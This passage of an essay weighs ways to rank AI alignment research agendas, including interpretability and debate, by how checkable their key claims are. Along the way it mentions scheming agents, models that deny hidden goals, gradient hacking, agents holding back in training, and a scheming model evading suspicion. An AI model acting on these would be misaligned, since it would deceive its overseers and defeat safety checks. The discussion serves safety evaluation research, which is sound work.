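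Supporters of the rule can reply that nobody has reliable probabilities for claims such as "the search missed no feature related to a goal". People may still be able to agree that this claim is harder to check than the others, which is the only comparison the rule requires. This is a good reason to use the rule for a rough ranking. It would still help to break the arguments down to a similar level of detail before comparing them, and to report how many claims each one depends on.

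### Hard to check does not mean improbable

The rule ranks agendas by checkability, but its justification is about probability, and a claim that is hard to check can be very probable. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a large neural network that filters spam. People can still be almost certain that it has no secret plan to deceive its users, because it only labels messages and nothing in its training would lead it to form such a plan. An argument that depended on this claim would rank low under the rule but would still be very likely to hold.

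Poor checkability limits how much people can learn. Suppose someone thinks a claim is 60 per cent likely to be true, and a test gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time. A positive result would raise the probability to about 97 per cent, and a negative one would lower it to about 7 per cent. If the test were right only 55 per cent of the time, the probability would change little, rising to about 65 per cent or falling to about 55 per cent.

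The rule is therefore more useful for deciding where research could settle something than for deciding whether to release a system. Before a release, developers have to ask how probable the claim already is. Background knowledge makes the claim about the spam filter safe to accept, but it gives much less assurance about advanced AI. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, writes that high confidence about a complex property of a complex system across many unpredictable situations is fairly implausible. If he is right, a hard-to-check claim about such a system will seldom be probable enough at the outset to make checking unnecessary.

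### More than one route to the conclusion

The removal test also has a problem when two separate arguments support the same conclusion. Suppose developers want to show that a model won't cause serious harm in a particular setting. They use interpretability to argue that it has no hidden goal, and they also argue that their monitoring would stop any harmful action even if it had one. Removing a claim from either argument leaves the other intact. The conclusion doesn't depend on any single claim, so the weakest-claim rule has nothing to rank.

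Google DeepMind's team, for example, gives two reasons for its approach in the section of its post on which beliefs the approach depends on. It wants to help ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) goes well, and it wants its research to pay off within about ten years. The team says either reason is enough to justify part of the approach, so a reader who rejects only one can still accept that part.

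One repair is to delete claims in groups, taking at least one from each route. People can then score each route by its hardest-to-check claim and give the whole argument the score of its best route. This produces an answer, but it gives no credit for a second route. If two independent routes each have a 70 per cent chance of being sound, the probability that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 91 per cent, but the repaired rule would score the pair no higher than one route alone.

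An agenda may be most useful as a backup to another. Nanda thinks neither interpretability nor behavioural tests will give high reliability for systems far more intelligent than people. He still wants both in a portfolio of safeguards, because interpretability can add a "de-correlated signal", meaning evidence unlikely to be wrong for the same reasons as the rest. Someone who ranked the two agendas separately by their hardest-to-check claims would give both a low score and miss the value of combining them.

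Extra routes help less when they share an assumption. Suppose the arguments from interpretability and monitoring both assume that the model behaves in use much as it did in tests, and there is an 80 per cent chance that this is true. If each route independently has a 70 per cent chance of being sound when the assumption holds, and neither works when it doesn't, the probability that at least one works is 0.8 × 0.91, or about 73 per cent. The overall case therefore depends on the shared assumption, but not on any other single claim in either route.

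Some supposed routes also add very little, such as asking the model whether it has a hidden goal. Barez and colleagues say that a model's own report can't establish the absence of deceptive reasoning or hidden objectives. A model with a hidden goal would have a reason to deny it, so developers would expect a denial whether or not the model had one.

### When sound results share a mistake

Shared assumptions cause more trouble when people combine a large body of research. Bowkis and colleagues argue that an overall safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every result in it is correct within its stated uncertainty. They imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new AI agent is not scheming. A reader who treats the papers as independent would conclude that scheming is very unlikely. But the papers might all assume the same theory of how agents behave, and if that theory is wrong,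 all ten could be misleading.

Suppose someone gives scheming a probability of 50 per cent before reading the ten papers, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the ten results together are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely if the agent is not scheming, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is, a scheming agent would produce the same reassuring results as any other. The results are then 0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1, or about 0.101, times as likely from a scheming agent as from one that isn't scheming. The probability of scheming is 0.101 ÷ 1.101, or about 9 per cent, which is about ninety times the figure that assumed independence. Even a thousand more papers based on the same theory could not bring it below 9 per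 cent.

The agenda's case depends on a theory that all ten papers assume. Removing any one paper would not reveal this, because the other nine would still seem to make a strong case. People will find the dependence only if they apply the removal test to the papers' assumptions as well as their results.

Bowkis and colleagues describe three sources of such correlations:

- AI agents that do the research may have the same weights, training data and reward model, and therefore make the same mistakes.
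- Human reviewers may have the same biases.
- Research projects may rely on the same assumptions, methods and concepts.

Comparing papers two at a time can miss ways they are related, because three findings can be independent in every pair and still depend on one another as a group. For example, if two people each toss a fair coin, knowing one result doesn't help you predict the other, or whether the two match, but knowing both tells you whether they match.

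Correlations can also appear suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to manipulate its own training (gradient hacking). Every paper that assumed agents couldn't do this would then fail at once. Someone who had estimated the correlations from earlier papers' successes and failures would have had no warning.

One response is to base the assessment on a few key papers, which simplifies the relationships between them. But if an AI agent picks the papers, the assessment depends on the agent's judgement about which ones matter. Another response, from research on safety cases in other fields, is to use a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that links claims to the evidence and assumptions behind them, with probabilities for how each depends on the others. The ten papers would all connect to the theory they share, so a lower probability for the theory would weaken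 all of them. This works only for dependencies that somebody has thought to include.

Lan and colleagues propose something similar for interpretability, with audits that trace the assumptions, experiments and other claims each claim depends on. An audit could show that many apparently separate findings depend on one assumption, which would make the weakest-claim rule much easier to apply. Judging whether the list of dependencies is complete would still be difficult, for the same reason that showing a feature dictionary is complete is difficult.

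### What if every agenda ties?

Most agendas need their results to hold for systems more capable than the ones researchers can test today. Gao says that every alignment agenda has to deal with the likelihood that future AI will look very different from current models. Similarly, Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can now test alignment methods reliably only on models that are weaker than people. If the hardest-to-check claim that every agenda depends on is that its results will hold for more capable systems, the weakest-claim rule ranks all the agendas equally.

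If two agendas tie on their hardest-to-check claim, people can compare the next-hardest claims they depend on, then the ones after that if necessary. Suppose one agenda's claims score 1, 2 and 5 for checkability on a five-point scale, and another's score 1, 4 and 4. Both have a lowest score of 1, but the second agenda ranks higher because its second-lowest score is 4 rather than 2.

This makes the ranking sensitive to small errors at the bottom of the scale. If a rater changed one agenda's lowest score from 1 to 2, that agenda would rank above the other whatever its other scores were. The method is therefore safer when the lowest scores are clearly tied, as they are when both agendas depend on the same assumption.

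"This method will work on stronger systems" may be a slightly different claim for each method, though, and people may have better evidence for some versions than for others. Gao argues for full understanding partly on the grounds that it would make this claim easier to judge, because researchers would know what the method relies on. Google DeepMind's team instead expects that, if dangerous systems arrive soon, they will probably be fairly similar to current language models, so studying the best current models is a reasonable way to prepare. Neither argument can be tested directly yet, but researchers could gather evidence for one over the other by recording which methods they expect to keep working on the next generation of models, and why, then seeing whose predictions are right.

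If all the agendas tied at the bottom, that would also be worth reporting, because it would mean no agenda can yet offer a checkable case for much stronger systems. A developer should know this before relying on the agenda with the highest average.

### Ranking higher by promising less

Researchers can raise an agenda's rank by dropping the conclusion that depends on its hardest-to-check claim. If they stop claiming that a model has no hidden goal, and claim only to explain particular incidents, they no longer have to show that they have found every relevant feature. This change doesn't make anyone better at finding hidden goals. In the extreme case, an agenda limited to explaining how one small network adds would rank above almost all others.

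In its post, Google DeepMind's team answers a version of this complaint: "Aren't You Just Giving Up?" The team says it has, strictly speaking, given up on complete reverse-engineering, but not on making advanced AI go well. It considers the pragmatic approach more promising for that purpose and thinks nearly complete understanding isn't necessary.

Ranking agendas by their hardest-to-check claim doesn't show whether a high-ranked agenda has found a better way to reach the same goal or has chosen an easier goal. The easier goal may still be the right choice, because a modest claim that people can check is often worth more than an ambitious one they can't. Comparing only arguments for the same conclusion would help separate the two cases. For example, if the question is whether a model has a hidden goal, an explanation of one incident is not a complete answer, and it shouldn't rank above an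 attempt at a complete answer just because it is easier to check.

When an agenda covers only part of the problem, the argument needs a separate claim about the rest. For example, an argument that uses interpretability only to investigate suspicious incidents also needs the claim that someone will notice the incidents. If a scheming model could avoid suspicion altogether, the conclusion depends on that claim, which may be about as hard to check as the claim about coverage that the researchers gave up.

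### The lowest-rating rule in medicine

Medicine has a rule of the same kind. Groups that write clinical guidelines often use GRADE, a system for rating how certain the evidence is about a treatment's effects. Lan and colleagues cite GRADE as a precedent for the guidelines they would like interpretability researchers to develop.

A panel using GRADE first decides which outcomes matter to patients and which of those are critical to the decision. It then rates the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. The overall rating is generally the lowest rating given to any critical outcome. Suppose large trials provide high-certainty evidence that a drug prevents strokes, but there is only low-certainty evidence about whether it causes serious bleeding. If both outcomes are critical, the overall rating is low.

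The reasoning resembles the removal test. A panel can't responsibly recommend the drug without some idea of both its benefits and its harms, and excellent evidence about strokes doesn't show how often patients bleed. Only critical outcomes affect the overall rating, just as only load-bearing claims affect an agenda's rank.

Several of the same criticisms apply to the rule. Someone who sees only the overall rating won't know that the evidence about strokes is strong, which is a reason to publish the ratings for each outcome as well. The rule also doesn't distinguish a treatment with one uncertain outcome from a treatment with five. And a low rating for bleeding means only that the evidence doesn't settle whether the drug causes it, not that the drug probably does.

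The lowest rating can also mislead if the uncertain outcome wouldn't change the decision. If the drug prevented so many deaths that doctors would recommend it even at the highest plausible rate of bleeding, the evidence about bleeding would not be critical to their decision. A panel that treated it as critical would make the case for the drug look weaker than it is.

The overall rating therefore depends heavily on which outcomes the panel calls critical. In the example, taking bleeding off the list would raise the rating from low to high without any new trials. A panel can guard against this by choosing the critical outcomes before it looks at the evidence. People who rank alignment agendas could likewise agree on the conclusion and the claims it depends on before anyone scores those claims.

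## Smaller units of evaluation: tasks, claims, and claims with their evidence

The weakest-claim rule still gives a whole agenda a single rank. People can instead evaluate something smaller, such as a family of methods, a type of research task, a single claim, or a claim together with its evidence. Evaluating smaller units hides less variation but requires many more verdicts.

### Families of methods

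Lee and colleagues judge four families of interpretability methods by three standards. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could in principle prove it wrong. Findings are reproducible if a method identifies the same mechanism in repeated runs and under small changes. Findings are predictive if they imply what a model will do in untested conditions.

| Family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
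|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model has to reach its answer through concepts that experts have labelled. In a study of knee X-rays, the model performed significantly better when experts corrected it, but such labels don't easily carry over to other tasks.

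Lee and colleagues use an example from translation to explain why reproducibility isn't enough. Suppose every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose a masculine word might respond to the person's profession or to their sex. Repeating the analysis on this data can't show which, because the two readings differ only in what they predict for a man who isn't a doctor or a woman who is.

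No family in the table meets all three standards. Lee and colleagues don't explain how they chose the ratings, so another team can't repeat the process. Each rating also covers very different claims. Attention maps get "no" for falsifiability, but Haklay and colleagues tested a published claim about where one attention head looks and found it held in only 42 per cent of cases. Sparse autoencoders get "no" for reproducibility, although about half of the entries in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries reappeared in nearly every run.

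Knowing the type of research still helps somewhat. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of claims with their evidence in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. The average share of overstated claims was 64 per cent in 16 papers on circuit discovery and 35 per cent in seven on applied work. A reader who knew only a paper's type would have some reason to be more careful with circuit discovery, but couldn't tell which claims were overstated.

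### Types of research task

Africa divides research tasks into four categories, according to how soon AI systems are likely to do them. The division is based on five properties: how easily people can verify the output, how well specified the task is, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists, and how many fields the task combines.

| Category | Examples from alignment |
|---|---|
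| A. Specified technical work | Training a sparse autoencoder with given settings; implementing a debate protocol from a specification |
| B. Open-ended technical work | Working out what a feature represents; proving a new property of a debate protocol |
| C. Making a vague concern precise | Defining deceptive alignment well enough to test for it |
| D. Strategic judgement | Combining different kinds of evidence to decide how far to trust a model |

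Interpretability and debate both appear in more than one category, which a single score for either would hide. Africa expected AI to take over nearly all of category A within 6 to 12 months of March 2026, and no step change in category C within 18 months. These are one researcher's forecasts, and Africa calls the numerical evidence on category C thin. Nobody appears to have tested whether other people would sort the same tasks the same way. The later experiments with AI agents fit the forecasts reasonably well, but they were not designed to test these categories.

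Task categories are more useful for deciding who should do a piece of work than for deciding whether to believe the result, because a task can be hard to do and easy to check. Finding a new proof about debate belongs in category B, yet mathematicians can check the finished proof line by line. Conversely, training a sparse autoencoder is routine, but people use the result to support claims ranging from "it reconstructs 89 per cent of the variance" to "its entries are the model's own units".

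### Single claims

Evaluating claims one at a time separates these two statements. But a claim's wording alone doesn't determine how checkable it is, since the evidence for a claim that uses "encodes" may be a probe's accuracy or an intervention.

Reading beyond the abstract doesn't solve the problem. Joshi and colleagues considered whether authors overstate claims in abstracts only because space is short. They found that 72 of 135 claims in abstracts (53.3 per cent) were worded too strongly, compared with 27 of 51 elsewhere (52.9 per cent).

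Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state three things with each claim: the estimand (the exact quantity that would answer the question), the interventions needed to measure it, and the equivalence class (all the explanations that the evidence can't tell apart).

How much the third item matters depends on how the claim will be used. An explanation that mixes several concepts can be enough for sorting inputs into two classes, as long as the classes remain separable. Steering a model towards a concept requires finding the right group of directions, and editing one stored fact requires finding the individual element. Because an explanation can be precise enough for one purpose and too vague for another, a useful record also states the claim's intended use.

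### A sample record

The table below records three interpretability claims in six fields. Nobody has asserted the third claim, but anyone using that dictionary to argue that there is no hidden goal would have to rely on it.

| | Adding network | Indirect-object circuit | Dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | This network adds by combining rotations at five frequencies | These 26 attention heads are enough for GPT-2 small to prefer the right name | The dictionary contains every feature that a hidden goal would use |
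| Scope | One network, all 12,769 inputs | Prompts from 15 templates, with the other heads fixed at average activity and the neuron layers left running | One layer of one model, every possible input |
| Evidence | Removing any of the five frequencies raised the loss; removing everything else lowered it | The heads kept 87 per cent of the model's average preference | Many entries respond to recognisable concepts, but only about 60 per cent of London boroughs had one |
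| Rival explanations excluded | Memorised answers; a second method hidden in the remaining activity | An arbitrary set of heads would do as well | None |
| Check available | Repeat every input and ablation | Repeat the test with other prompts and ablations | Search for known concepts or planted flaws, which can refute the claim but not confirm it |
| What depends on it | The case that reverse-engineering can work at all | Its use as a standard test case; stronger claims about how the model works | Any argument from this dictionary that the model has no hidden goal |

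Small changes in wording would change most of a column. If the second claim called the 26 heads *the* mechanism, it would need a wider scope and more evidence. A reader comparing the two versions would see that the stronger claim had no added evidence behind it.

The last two rows also show that the claim a developer would most want to rely on is the one without an adequate check.

### An audit system for claims

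Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform where researchers would keep such information up to date and collect replications, criticisms and negative results that seldom become papers. For example, someone retested the indirect-object circuit with causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the original effect, but this result appeared in a comment on a forum post, where few readers of the original paper would find it.

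On the platform, each claim would have links to the plots, experiments and assumptions that support it. Users could open each link to see what lies behind it, mark it as weak or strong, or copy the whole graph of links and build a rival version. If an assumption turned out to be false, the system would mark the claims that depend on it as dubious and alert the people following them. Lan and colleagues don't expect any graph to be complete, because the chain of reasons behind a claim may never end.

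Lan and colleagues also sketch a way to grade claims that a circuit is minimal, meaning it contains nothing unnecessary. A program would combine measurements, such as the circuit's size and the drop in performance when each connection is removed, into a score between 0 and 1. Fixed thresholds would then convert the score into a grade from A to E. They don't report grades for any real circuit.

The meaning of the number is also unclear. A score of 0.9 could mean that the circuit is nearly minimal, or that there is a 90 per cent chance that it is exactly minimal. The proposed method works with degrees of truth, which fits the first reading, but Lan and colleagues also describe its output as calibrated confidence, which fits the second. To check the calibration, researchers would need many circuits that they already knew to be minimal or not.

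They tried only one part, a checklist of ten items. A language model reads a written explanation and decides whether it gives clear evidence for each item. A toy explanation of an indirect-object circuit passed eight items and failed two. It lacked results from several random seeds, and it didn't explore what happens when the software has to choose between equally good components to remove. The second omission matters because Sheng and Fu found that the way software settles ties can decide whether two circuits appear to overlap.

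One toy example can't show how often the checklist gives the right answer. One of the eight passes required only a claim that the circuit is small or minimal. More seriously, the language model examines only the text, so an author could pass an item by describing a badly run test.

Lan and colleagues describe a more thorough audit in an invented medical case, where researchers say they have found the components that let a model flag possible heart attacks. The auditors reproduce the main results but notice that the researchers measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors instead measure the difference between the scores for "urgent" and "not urgent", several supposedly important components have almost no effect or the opposite effect. The claim fails even though the experiment was reproducible. A real audit of this kind would need auditors with the expertise to question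 the metric, and the proposed platform has no users yet.

### Five dimensions

Barez and colleagues describe earlier proposals, including the one by Lan and colleagues, as largely conceptual. Their own framework divides the evaluation of interpretability findings into five dimensions, with suggested measurements for each.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match the effects of intervening? | Correlation between the two |
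| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified components account for? | Share of inputs on which they have a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement across seeds or paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Change in performance after ablation |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Improvement in their predictions of the model's behaviour |

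Sufficiency is the model's performance with only the identified components active, divided by its normal performance. For the indirect-object circuit, it is 0.87 with Wang and colleagues' ablation. Necessity is 1 minus the ratio of performance without the components to normal performance. The name mover heads would score only 0.05 for necessity, although they do the copying in the intact model, because backup heads take over when the name movers are removed.

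Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours. Suppose an intervention has an effect of 2 on the target and 0.5 on each control. With two controls, specificity is 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67. With ten, it is 2 ÷ 7, or about 0.29. A researcher who is more thorough and tests more controls therefore gets a worse score for the same intervention. People can compare these scores only if they agree on the controls beforehand.

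Researchers have used many of these measurements separately, but the survey doesn't report a trial that applied all five dimensions to the same claim. Barez and colleagues say that other metrics may suit some cases better, that thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis, and that a full evaluation could require too many resources for large studies. They recommend reporting all five results, including unfavourable ones, which preserves more information than combining them into a total.

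### Would different raters agree?

These proposals help little if two competent people fill in the same record differently. There seems to be no published study of whether people agree on how checkable alignment claims are, so the nearest evidence comes from related judgements.

In Joshi and colleagues' study, seven language models coded the same claims. Their agreement was 0.66 on what a method can establish and 0.56 on what the wording asserts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Only the first met the standard of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set beforehand. Agreement on how confident to be in each classification was only 0.11. Ratings also changed with the procedure. Claude Opus 4.5 rated 53.5 per cent of claims as overstated in the main study but 41.9 per cent when an automated program ran it with a fixed prompt.

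Language models may also agree because they share training data, so evidence from people is more useful. *HERA* (2026), a study of an AI agent that measures quantum devices, had two experts grade 145 items from the agent's research claims. They gave the same grade to 65 per cent of the items, short of the 70 per cent or more that the researchers had predicted before the second expert saw the claims. Agreement was higher for decisions (78 per cent) than for inferences (57 per cent). Corrected for chance, overall agreement was 0.38.

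For comparison, *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014) cites an analysis of 48 studies in which peer reviewers' average agreement, also adjusted for chance, was only 0.17. This might suggest that people agree more about single claims than about whole papers, but the comparison is weak because the reviewers answered different questions on different scales and *HERA* had only two experts.

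*Decide less, communicate more* (2025) addresses checkability more directly. Five medical experts judged five claims against the same research abstracts. In 20 of the 25 judgements, they said that none of the abstracts was relevant, so they couldn't verify the claim. They were unanimous about this for three claims. On each of the other two, they disagreed about whether any abstract was relevant, with five of the ten judgements being that none was. Perhaps people easily recognise claims that can't be checked with the evidence at hand and disagree more about the cases in between, but five claims are far too few to establish this.

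Practice can help annotators agree. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), a paper on picking out verifiable claims in text, agreement between annotators rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final one. Alignment researchers could test directly whether seeing a full record helps by asking some people to rate claims for checkability from the wording alone and others to rate them from the full record. They could then compare how much each group agreed and how well its ratings predicted which claims later studies settled.

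### Claims don't face tests alone

A deeper objection is that nobody can evaluate a claim by itself. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment in physics never tests an isolated hypothesis, because deriving a prediction also requires other assumptions, including some about the instruments. A failed prediction therefore shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument to knowledge in general.

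Astronomers faced this problem in the 1840s, when the orbit of Uranus didn't match what they had calculated from Newton's laws. They kept the laws and questioned the assumption that they knew all the large planets. In 1846 they found Neptune close to its predicted position.

Tests of circuits also depend on background assumptions, such as which metric to use and what to replace an ablated component's activity with. Mahale decided beforehand that even the most lenient of three standards would require 80 per cent of the analyses to support the same statement about GPT-2's circuit. The most common statement was supported by 41 per cent. When the statements mention only layers, 48 per cent of the analyses pointed to early layers and 44 per cent to late ones. Many of those circuits were poor, but someone who found a late circuit after a colleague had reported an early one still couldn't tell from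 the two results alone whether the colleague was wrong about the model or had chosen different settings.

This is a good argument for recording background assumptions along with a claim. No record can list them all, but people can test the important ones separately. Astronomers could look for Neptune through a telescope, and researchers can try an ablation method on a compiled network whose circuit they already know. The argument is a weaker defence of agenda scores, because different agendas can share assumptions. For example, a study of debate and a study of sparse autoencoders may both rely on the same AI model as a judge.

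The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a better reason to evaluate whole agendas. He argued that scientists work in research programmes, each with a core of central ideas and a surrounding belt of assumptions that they revise when predictions fail. He judged a programme by how these revisions turned out over time. It progresses if they lead to new predictions and some of those come true, as with Neptune, and degenerates if they only explain away failures. In the nineteenth century, astronomers also proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to account for oddities in Mercury's orbit, but nobody found it, and general relativity later explained the orbit without it.

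A record of one claim on one date can't show this kind of progress. For example, debate researchers responded to obfuscated arguments by designing new protocols. Lakatos would ask whether the new protocols also lead to a prediction that turns out to be true, such as that a trained estimator will resist obfuscation about products of large primes. Answering this requires the agenda's history, which dated records would make much easier to follow. Lakatos's method also measures something different from checkability. An agenda could be making good progress while its most important claim remains untestable, and he thought people should give young programmes time to develop.

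### Cost and box-ticking

Records take time to write and check. Joshi and colleagues' sample had about 3.7 claims per paper. If a full record took two hours for each claim, recording the claims in 1,000 similar papers would take about 7,400 hours, or roughly four years of one person's work. Language models can do the simpler parts for less. In the same study, they made 1,468 classifications for about $139, or less than ten cents each. But the models only compared wording with methods. They didn't do the more expensive work of rerunning experiments and looking for rival explanations.

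People could reduce the work by recording only the claims that a decision depends on. A claim about hidden goals deserves a full audit before a developer relies on it, but the original paper may be enough for a toy-network result that no safety argument uses.

Box-ticking may be harder to prevent. If journals or funders required a field for rival explanations, some authors would list a few weak ones and dismiss them. AI agents trained to write acceptable records would have an incentive to do the same. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and suggest treating guidelines as an aid to discussion rather than proof of quality. As a further safeguard, someone outside the team could choose a few records at random and repeat the checks they describe.

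### Agenda profiles

Even with perfect records, people would still need to choose between agendas. A funder with money for one new group can't base the decision on thousands of separate claims. One option is to report each agenda as a profile that sorts its main claims by how well people can check them. A short profile of debate and interpretability might look like this:

| How far people can check it now | Debate: an AI research agent rarely gives wrong answers | Interpretability: a model has no hidden goal |
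|---|---|---|
| Almost completely | The theorem about the protocol follows from its assumptions | No description in the dictionary mentions a hidden goal |
| Partly | Human judges make few systematic errors | The descriptions are accurate enough to reveal a goal |
| Hardly at all | The agent did not hold back in training | The dictionary contains every feature related to a goal |

A single score would hide the bottom row. The profile also helps a funder consider what a grant would change. More proofs about debate would add to the top row, which is already strong, while a good test for whether an agent is holding back could move a claim up from the bottom. For interpretability, measuring how often a search finds planted goals would also help, though modestly.

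But the profile is enough to rank one agenda above another only if that agenda is ahead at every level for the same conclusion. Otherwise the funder has to decide which claims matter most, and also consider cost, the chance of success and how much other funders are already spending. Two careful people could therefore read the same profile and fund different agendas. This isn't a serious fault if their priorities differ, because a single score would only hide that disagreement in its weights.

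The choice of claims is a bigger weakness. Whoever draws up the profile can make an agenda look better by splitting one easy claim into five or leaving out an awkward assumption. A busy committee may also turn the profile back into a score by counting rows. Both problems are smaller if people agree on the conclusion and the claims it depends on before anyone rates those claims, as GRADE panels can agree on critical outcomes in advance.

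It is unclear whether profiles would improve funding decisions, but funders could test this. They could give one group of reviewers a single score for each agenda and another group a profile of each. Both groups would then predict which of the agendas' unsettled claims researchers will manage to test within two years. If the reviewers with profiles predicted no better, the extra detail would be hard to justify for funding decisions.
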